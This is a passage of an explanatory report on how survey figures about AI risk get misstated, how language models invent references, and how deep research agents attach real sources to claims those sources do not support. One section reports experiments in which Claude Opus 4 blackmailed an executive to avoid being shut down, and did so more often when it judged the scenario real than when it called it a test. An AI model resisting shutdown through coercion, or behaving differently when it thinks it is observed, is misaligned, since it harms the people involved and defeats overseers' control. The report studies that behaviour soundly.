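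Tegmark's sentence would be accurate, and only a little longer, if it said that the median AI researcher who replied to a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Someone who prefers the 10% threshold can write that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome of this kind. Both versions need "who replied" or "respondents" because the figures cover only the researchers who answered.

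### "Only 3%" of researchers

Other writers have made researchers sound less worried than the evidence supports. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers and asked, among other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 answers into topics and found that 3.4%, about 126, named existential risk. They write in their abstract that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" such risks, which is a fair summary of the answers.

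Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treated respondents' greatest worry as their only worry. Karanam, a member of the London team, came close to doing the same in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The article itself is more careful and mentions that a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

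A question that allows only one answer can't measure how many people have a particular worry. Only 4.0% of the answers in the same survey concerned privacy, yet when respondents could tick several harms from a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three. Misinformation was the main worry in 8.8% of answers, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30% of respondents said the same about a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe.

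The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" and "disempowerment" were separate topics, with 4.0% and 1.0% of answers. One answer could belong to up to three topics, so the share of answers in at least one of the three is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Existential risk and related topics would still be the main worry of only a small minority, which is what the team set out to show.

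Intelligibberish made a second change that resembles Harris's and Tegmark's. It reported that 21% of the experts in a survey by Severin Field had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. A few paragraphs later, it changed this to "21% of AI researchers". The claim about the whole profession is based on Field's survey of 111 people, about 23 of whom had heard of the term.

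The two survey teams disagree about the London response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. The London team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 completed it and 4,260 remained in the final analysis. The London team counted everyone who started, while AI Impacts counted only the people in the final analysis, although its own 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. If both teams counted completed surveys as a share of invitations, the rates would be 5.3% for London and 13.2% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts would still have the higher rate, but by a smaller margin than its *FAQ* suggests.

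### Personal odds

Individual researchers also give probabilities of disaster, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines this as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to work it out. The definition doesn't specify what counts as doom or give a time frame.

Evan Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. In September 2026, Hubinger backed a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports that Hubinger personally puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

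The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines "chance" with "could", so read strictly, it gives the probability that something is possible, which is hard to interpret. It also omits the ten-year period in Hubinger's estimate. A 10% chance of extinction at any time in the future is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance within ten years, so the headline understates his estimate.

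Axios presented Hubinger's position as one that other leading figures had long shared, and listed their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest of the three but refers to a broader event, so he may well think extinction is less likely than Hubinger does. Only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline in the article.

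### Blackmail rates and time horizons

Results of tests on AI models, like survey results, need to be reported with their conditions. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on agentic misalignment, its term for autonomous models acting against the organisation they work for. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

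The model blackmailed someone in 96% of repeated runs of one scenario, which the researchers had designed to leave it few other ways to avoid replacement. The figure doesn't estimate how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside its tests. The figure also doesn't apply to AI models in general, because some other models had much lower rates.

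The firm was fictional, but that is also no reason to dismiss the result. In another version, the researchers told Claude to consider whether the situation was a test. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called the situation a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious exercise.

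METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The tasks are mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Later models have far longer horizons, but they are still defined by a 50% success rate.

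An hour here is the time a person would need. The model may finish in a few minutes, so a time horizon is not the length of time for which it can work alone. The success rate of 50% is just as easy to forget. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was only about 15 minutes. METR assumes that the success rate falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. With horizons of 60 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, the curve for a task of t minutes is

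P(success) = 1/(1 + t/60).

The model has a 90% chance of success only on tasks that take a person less than 7 minutes, so the one-hour figure would badly mislead a manager who wants reliable work. But the curve also gives the model a 20% chance on a task that takes a person four hours, so a writer who treats the horizon as the longest task a model can do understates its abilities. That mistake could matter more than the one about reliability if the task is dangerous and needs to succeed only once.

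### No known error rate

Nobody appears to have measured how often writing about AI risk misstates its sources. The number of errors described here is a poor guide to how common such errors are, because most are in prominent claims or headlines, which people check more than an ordinary sentence in a policy report. Anyone repeating the medical studies for this subject would first have to decide which texts to sample, since the same figure may appear in a journal article, a talk and a social media post, and only the article is likely to have a reference to check.

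## References that language models invent

Software can usually find out whether a cited work exists by searching a database, so researchers have checked millions of papers for invented references. No study of quotation errors has covered nearly as many.

### Why a model produces a reference that does not exist

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, finished his doctorate in 2001. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. The chatbots, which did not search the web, each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year. One placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007.

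The team begins its explanation with the base model, which is a language model after pretraining but before developers train it to be helpful and accurate. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its corpus. This works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling. But nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date has to guess.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. With so many single mentions, the corpus has probably missed many other people altogether. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next mention would be of a new person at 200/1,000, or 20%. A base model that imitates this kind of text will also state birthdays for people whose birthdays the corpus lacks, and nearly all of those dates will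 be wrong. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not be in the birthdays that appear once, which only help estimate how many are missing.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result that relates writing to judging. They take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. They then prove that

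error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their share of the training text. The team argues that pretraining keeps δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them.

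A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would imitate human text poorly. The proof also assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors, so the true error rate may be higher.

A famous paper's title, authors and page numbers appear in thousands of reference lists, but an obscure paper's may appear in only one or two. A paper's subject gives some clue to its title and likely authors, but none to its page numbers. A model can therefore produce a title that suits the topic and the name of someone who works on it, then complete the reference with plausible numbers.

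Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how most tests are graded. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The team wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

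A user who demands references leaves a model as little room to abstain as an exam does. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation demands had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written under freer instructions more often had unsupported claims. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few documents, but the direction fits the theory.

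### Newer models invent fewer

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They could not find 55% of the works it cited. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invented references, though some still did. In a commentary with the same title, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

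Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT about 100 legal drafting tasks each and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57% of its citations. The documents averaged about ten citations each. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation if errors were independent.

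These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ and GPT-5.1 is older than the models that Queen and Zou highlight. Neither result measures how many invented references get published. That also depends on how many authors use a model, which model they use and whether they look up the references it gives them. If a model's error rate falls to a tenth but authors take twenty times as many references from it, the number of invented references doubles.

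### An excess of references that nobody can find

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources are preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, from which they took a 10% sample.

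They searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real works still failed to match because they were obscure or the software had garbled the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they used the earlier level as a baseline and counted only the excess. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths the same way, because death certificates rarely mention heat. The method estimates how many references were invented but can't identify which ones.

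| Archive | References examined | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimates 146,932 invented references across the four collections for all of 2025. Its data end in August, so it projected the last four months. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team had to extrapolate from a sample.

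The excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, which is some evidence against other causes, such as authors citing more works that the databases don't cover. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and the excess was a moderate 0.44, which leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. When the author names in invented references belonged to real people, those people had 69% more publications than the people credited on comparable real references. Kalai's theory also predicts this, because prolific authors' names appear more often in training data and a model is therefore more likely to produce them.

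Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, partly because they accept any reference whose title is real. Their Google Scholar step also accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can pass as real.

Most of the increase comes from papers with a few bad references each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Authors seem to accept a model's mostly real list of references without checking each one. The papers' last authors, who in many fields are the senior researchers, had published less than those of comparable papers before 2023: 62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central.

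### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of these. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. An estimated 78.8% of invented references nevertheless got through. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they mostly stop an invented reference only when they reject the paper for some other reason.

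Journals did little better. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true share may be somewhat lower if some of the unmatched works were real, because authors had no reason to remove those. But the table above also suggests that journals catch few invented references, since the peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central had a slightly higher rate than the unreviewed preprints on bioRxiv. Among biomedical journals, the rate differed clearly only in the most influential tenth, where it was lower, and the least influential tenth, where it was higher.

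Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began to study invented references after he nearly published one himself. *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), an interview in a Chinese newspaper, reports that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew that chatbots invent things. The chatbot had still added an invented reference, which Topaz missed through several revisions until the journal's editor questioned it.

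### One paper in 277

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, audited about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. Among the 97.1 million references they could verify, they found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) misstates the number of invented references as 4,406. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the correct number but calls the letter a systematic review.

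In 2023, 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. By 2025 the rate was 1 in 458, and for papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached 1 in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate. The twelvefold increase in many reports is for the number of invented references per paper, which grew faster because some papers had several. In one 2025 paper on a surgical topic, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. But 91% of affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes.

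Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, partly because many of the papers were new. The rate was highest in the final weeks that the audit covered.

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 in other articles. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz pointed out to 林, so any single reference in a review may be no more likely to be invented than one elsewhere. An invented reference could still do more harm in a review, because people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

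Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes to go from submission to publication. Publication time can't explain why the rise began at the same time on the preprint archives, where papers appear before peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause was a new generation of AI search tools and research assistants that supply references automatically.

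### Why the two audits disagree

The *Lancet* audit found 1 invented reference in about 24,000. For the same collection, Zhao and colleagues estimated 1 in 370 in August 2025, a rate 65 times as high.

Part of the gap exists because Topaz's team averaged over three years, including 2023, when invented references were rare. For early 2026, 林 reports 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 verified references per paper, this is about 1 in 6,900 references. The August 2025 estimate is still almost 19 times higher.

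The rest probably comes from what each team counted. According to Practical Neurology, the audit's stated limitations include excluding references without a PubMed identifier. About 23% of the references dropped out before verification. A work that does not exist should not have an identifier, so the excluded references probably include most of the invented ones. If only 1.2% of the excluded references were invented, they would account for all of Zhao's estimate. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article made a similar point and suggested that publishers' software had attached identifiers of real works to some of the invented references that the audit did find.

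Topaz's team also tested its system on 500 records to check how often it was right when it flagged a reference, but did not measure how many invented references it missed. Topaz told 林 that the accuracy was 91%. If this means that 9% of the flagged references were real, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms, far too few to affect the comparison.

The 4,046 are individual references that someone can look up and correct, and their number is close to a minimum. The 146,932 is an estimate of the total, and nobody can list the references behind it. The estimate is the better figure for describing how common invented references are, as long as the writer says it is an estimate.

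### The AI field's own papers

AI researchers know better than most authors that language models invent references. In late 2025, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Its software flagged references that it could not find, and its staff checked them by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the 100 references that the company listed, which came from 53 papers, or about 1% of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

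Some of the 100 invented references were obviously fake. One listed its first author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited an article on avatars to John Smith and Jane Doe. Others would have passed a quick check, such as one whose arXiv number led to a real paper with a different title and different authors.

Ansari classed 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Some of those 27 are ordinary citation errors. For example, one describes a real paper on reasoning tests but omits two authors, adds a false one and names the wrong conference. A reader could still find that paper by its title. Fewer than 100 of the cited works are therefore nonexistent, though GPTZero may also have missed some. Ansari classified all the references alone, so there is no measure of agreement between raters.

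In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. From about 742,000 references, they selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences and compared the titles with databases. This left 4,104 suspect references in 2,950 papers, and they checked these references by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

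Nine out of ten papers with a suspect reference had no invented references. Usually, software had misread the text. Invented references appeared in 5% of papers with only one suspect reference and 77% of those with four or more. Sakai's team also counted a reference as invented if the closest real paper differed in at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, so its total includes some citation errors.

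The EMNLP result gives a rough test of the two large audits. The papers there contained 177,818 references. About 690 of these would be invented at Zhao's August 2025 rate for arXiv, and about 26 at the *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026. Sakai's team found 154 papers with invented references, even though it examined only some kinds of reference and stopped checking a paper after finding one. This fits Zhao's rate much better, but the comparison is unfair to the *Lancet* audit because invented references are more common in computer science than in medicine.

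Computing education shows the same trend on a smaller scale. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or later. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in their data, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### How an invented reference gets a record

An invented reference may not have originated in the paper that cites it. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors also take references from Google Scholar and reference-management software, either of which may already contain the error. They advise against penalising authors solely because a paper contains an invented reference.

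Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it cannot find the work. Tay investigated one such entry in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. It looked like a chatbot's invention, but papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had already cited it. Someone who looks up the reference will find an entry with citations and may conclude that the work is real. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024.

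Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references, a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari infers that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it. This is possible, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint themselves, as physicists copied misprinted page numbers long before chatbots existed.

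### Reports for governments and clients

Invented references have also reached documents with more direct influence on policy. Ansari reports that the consulting firm Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars over a report with invented references, and also mentions corrections to the US government's "MAHA" report on children's health. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article whose headline stated that Trump administration officials had downplayed the MAHA report's fake citations. They also cite an April 2026 *New York Times* article in which a top law firm blamed AI for errors in a court filing.

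Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends had at least 14 fake references. In June 2026, a large report on AI by the consulting firm KPMG turned out to be full of AI hallucinations, as Hale (2026) reported for the technology site TechRadar. GPTZero warned at the time that fake citations were becoming more common. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the academic audits found the same trend.

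These cases were found because someone checked, so they don't show how many similar reports contain invented references. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse outside science, where there are no comparable databases and fewer people check. This is plausible, but their own results show that peer review removes few invented references, so its absence may matter less than they assume. An audit of policy reports would also need a different method, because such reports often cite web pages, news articles and other organisations' reports, which Zhao's team had to remove before it could count invented references.

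## Real sources that do not support what an AI-written report says

Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote a report on removing alcohol from wine that gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column. It cited a real study of alcohol-free wine for these temperatures, but the study described a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of deep research agents, presents this mismatch as a case study.

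A citation in an AI-written report is unsupported when the source is real but the number attributed to it is either missing from the page or refers to something else. Someone who checks only for invented references will miss this error, because the work exists, the link opens and the page is on the right subject.

### How a figure comes loose from its source

A deep research agent is usually a team of smaller agents, each a language model with its own instructions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how three open-source systems work. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, and researcher agents send queries to a search service. The service returns extracts from the top three pages and a short AI-written answer that summarises them, which the researchers turn into notes with references. An orchestrator then combines the notes into a report and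 decides which reference goes with which sentence, usually without consulting the pages themselves.

A claim can lose its source at any of these steps. While AI-Q was preparing a report on the US Space Force, the search service's summary mentioned a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages it summarised mentioned that commitment. A researcher agent copied the claim and the links into its notes, and the orchestrator passed the claim on to the reader with references to real articles.

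In another case, the error began in a researcher agent's notes. The agent wrote that, according to a 2023 OECD survey, large public pension investors held about 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure and public pension reserve funds held about 9%. It had found these figures in other documents, and the OECD report it cited did not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the reference.

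The orchestrator can also make the mistake itself. One AI-Q report gave the average duration of central banks' reserve portfolios as 10 months for one part and 27 months for another. The notes had credited these numbers to one World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different one.

### Working links and missing facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 14 models web search and research questions from a pool of 130, and asked for reports with links. Software split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. For each pair, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts. A language model judged the last two checks.

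For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models mostly failed earlier, producing a report with usable references in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

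Each model probably answered fewer than 130 questions. Every reported success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 questions per model. Some of the rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 attempts.

In a second experiment, the team limited how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
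|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%, but they mean percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

The paper attributes the decline to information overload, because a model combining more pages has more chances to mix them up. This is plausible, but the reports may also have changed. After two tool calls, an agent can write little more than a few general statements, but after 150 it may include many exact figures, which are easier to get wrong. The paper does not give the number of claims behind each percentage, and some of the samples may be tiny. For example, 78.6% could be 11 of 14 claims, and 80.0% could be 4 of 5. GPT-5.4's score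 also fell mainly in two jumps, with little change between 10 and 100 calls. The experiment is good evidence that extra searching did not make the references more reliable, but weaker evidence for the size of the decline.

### What the fact check counts as a failure

A claim failed if the judge found that the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left the matter uncertain. This standard is reasonable for a reader who wants proof, but a failed claim is not necessarily false, or even unsupported.

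The judge may not have seen the whole page. For the relevance test, the team cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a limit for the fact check. If they used the same shortened text, any figure that came later in a long report would have counted as missing. This would have affected the relevance scores much less, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic. Truncation could explain some of the gap between the two tests.

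The pairing rules also create failures. The software applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without their own link. If a passage has four sentences and the link was meant only for the last, the other three may fail. A sentence that needs two sources together can fail twice, because the judge compares it with each source separately.

Some unsupported claims may also have passed, since a claim only had to be consistent with the page. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to adjust it, but they do not report how often the judge agreed with people or which model they used.

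All six authors work for the consultancy PwC, which has a commercial interest in AI. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, and the missing agreement rate is a bigger concern. The support rates are probably too low. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the same rules applied to all of them, although those rules penalise a model that puts one link at the end of a long paragraph.

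### Which agent makes the mistake

Onweller's test shows that a claim and its source do not match, but not at which step the mismatch arose. Hirsch and colleagues tried to find that step by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. They sort the errors into four types. In a "hallucination", the agent's material does not fully support its sentence. In "uncited input reliance", the material supports the sentence but has no reference. In "uncited output", the material had a reference, but the agent left it out. In "insufficient citations", the agent attached a reference, but not all the ones the sentence needed.

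The team traced faulty sentences in the final reports for 20 questions back through the system. In AI-Q, they attributed 200 of the 236 errors (84.7%) to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were faults in the references. Nearly half were sentences with no reference at all, so the 84.7% includes more than unsupported citations.

This result seems to conflict with what the team found when it sampled each agent's work separately: AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sentences and its researcher agents in 71%. One reason is that much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first agent that made an error. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's reference, the tracing attributes the error only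 to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore probably understates the researcher agents' part.

The other two systems failed differently. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 53% of the errors, and the agent that drafts the chapters caused the rest. Some references pointed to the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every step, and the team traced all its errors to the orchestrator. Of these errors, 95% were hallucinations. The orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it.

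Most agents that summarised a single page made few errors. MS-Agent's page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's search answers, which combine several pages, had errors in 62%. Different models wrote the summaries and the answers, so the number of pages may not be the only cause.

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to try two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The second added a sentence telling the orchestrator to "NOT use information which is not backed by citations". With either change, citation recall (the share of sentences needing a reference that were supported by the references given) rose from 64.5% to about 70%, and the quality of the reports didn't noticeably change. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain of about 5 points could be partly luck. The added instruction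 worked better on missing references than on wrong ones. Sentences without a reference fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but reference faults of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%.

The automated judge in this study agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample of 50 sentences. It chose the same label as they did 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with a kappa of 0.71 between the annotators themselves.

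### Why other studies find higher accuracy

Rao and colleagues quote much better results from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for a Claude model with search. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public systems on 303 questions and found that 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate. Better models cannot fully explain the better results, because the models in Onweller's study were mostly newer.

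Much of the variation between studies comes from what each team counts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues divide the number of accurate citations by the number the system attached, so an uncited sentence does not lower the score. They also excluded the roughly 15% of pages that their software could not open. Their second measure is even more lenient because it counts a statement as supported if any source listed in the answer supports it. By that measure, only 12.5% of GPT-5's relevant statements lacked support. The GPT-5 figures need some caution because its scores on three other measures, which assess different things, are all exactly 87.5%. The automated judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.62).

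When a cited source does not support a claim, the AI system has often found another page that does. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages the system found but never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored almost as well for factual accuracy as properly cited ones (3.33 against 3.47). A number with the wrong reference may therefore well be right, even though the reader cannot check it.

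Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quote after each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims. The quotes supported at least part of 97.7% of claims, but every detail of only 37.1%. When the team also searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found the missing evidence for many of the rest, which raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. The measured accuracy of the same answers therefore depends on whether partial support counts and whether the evidence must appear in the quote itself.

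The lowest figure is based on a strict standard, as one of the failures shows. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the twelfth week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Raters in the medical quotation studies would have called this a minor error at most, and perhaps no error, because they could read the whole source.

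Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts statements or whole responses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier audit in which about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail, so a headline that quotes the second figure makes errors seem far more common than they are.

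### Models released since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Onweller's test on the latest models, but several other studies include them. In Zhang's strict count, the newer models scored from 33.1% (Kimi K3) to 73.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), while GPT-5.4, an older model, scored 75.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored low partly because its sentences are longer and contain more details that need support, although it also trailed GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them to quote evidence for every point, so the strict score depends partly on how a model selects its quotes, as well as on whether it correctly identifies what the source contains.

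Wu and colleagues used an automated grader to score the quality and support of the evidence in reports from nine agents on a scale of 0 to 100. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. A score of 86 does not mean that 86% of claims had support. These scores are also less reliable than the study's overall rankings, because the grader's choice of which report in a pair had better evidence matched a person's in only 59% of cases. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) ranks some of the same products differently for citation quality, with Claude at 67, ChatGPT at 64 and Gemini at 33. Staff of Meituan, which develops the competing LongCat agent, worked on both studies. Gemini scored well below the other two in both studies, but the results don't settle which product is best.

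Al Kalbani and colleagues ran a smaller test that people could check thoroughly. They gave three tools 102 papers that one of the researchers had already reviewed by hand, all containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, copied every quotation correctly, 201 in all. But they often misjudged whether a paper discussed the plume or only mentioned it, an error that an automatic search for the quoted words would not have caught. Codex misread 79% of the 84 passing mentions as real discussions, and Claude Code misread 40%.

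The third tool, Google's NotebookLM, altered 7 of its 101 quotations. In a separate literature review, it used only two quotations and credited one of them to a paper that did not contain it. That quotation came from a referee's comments on the manuscript.

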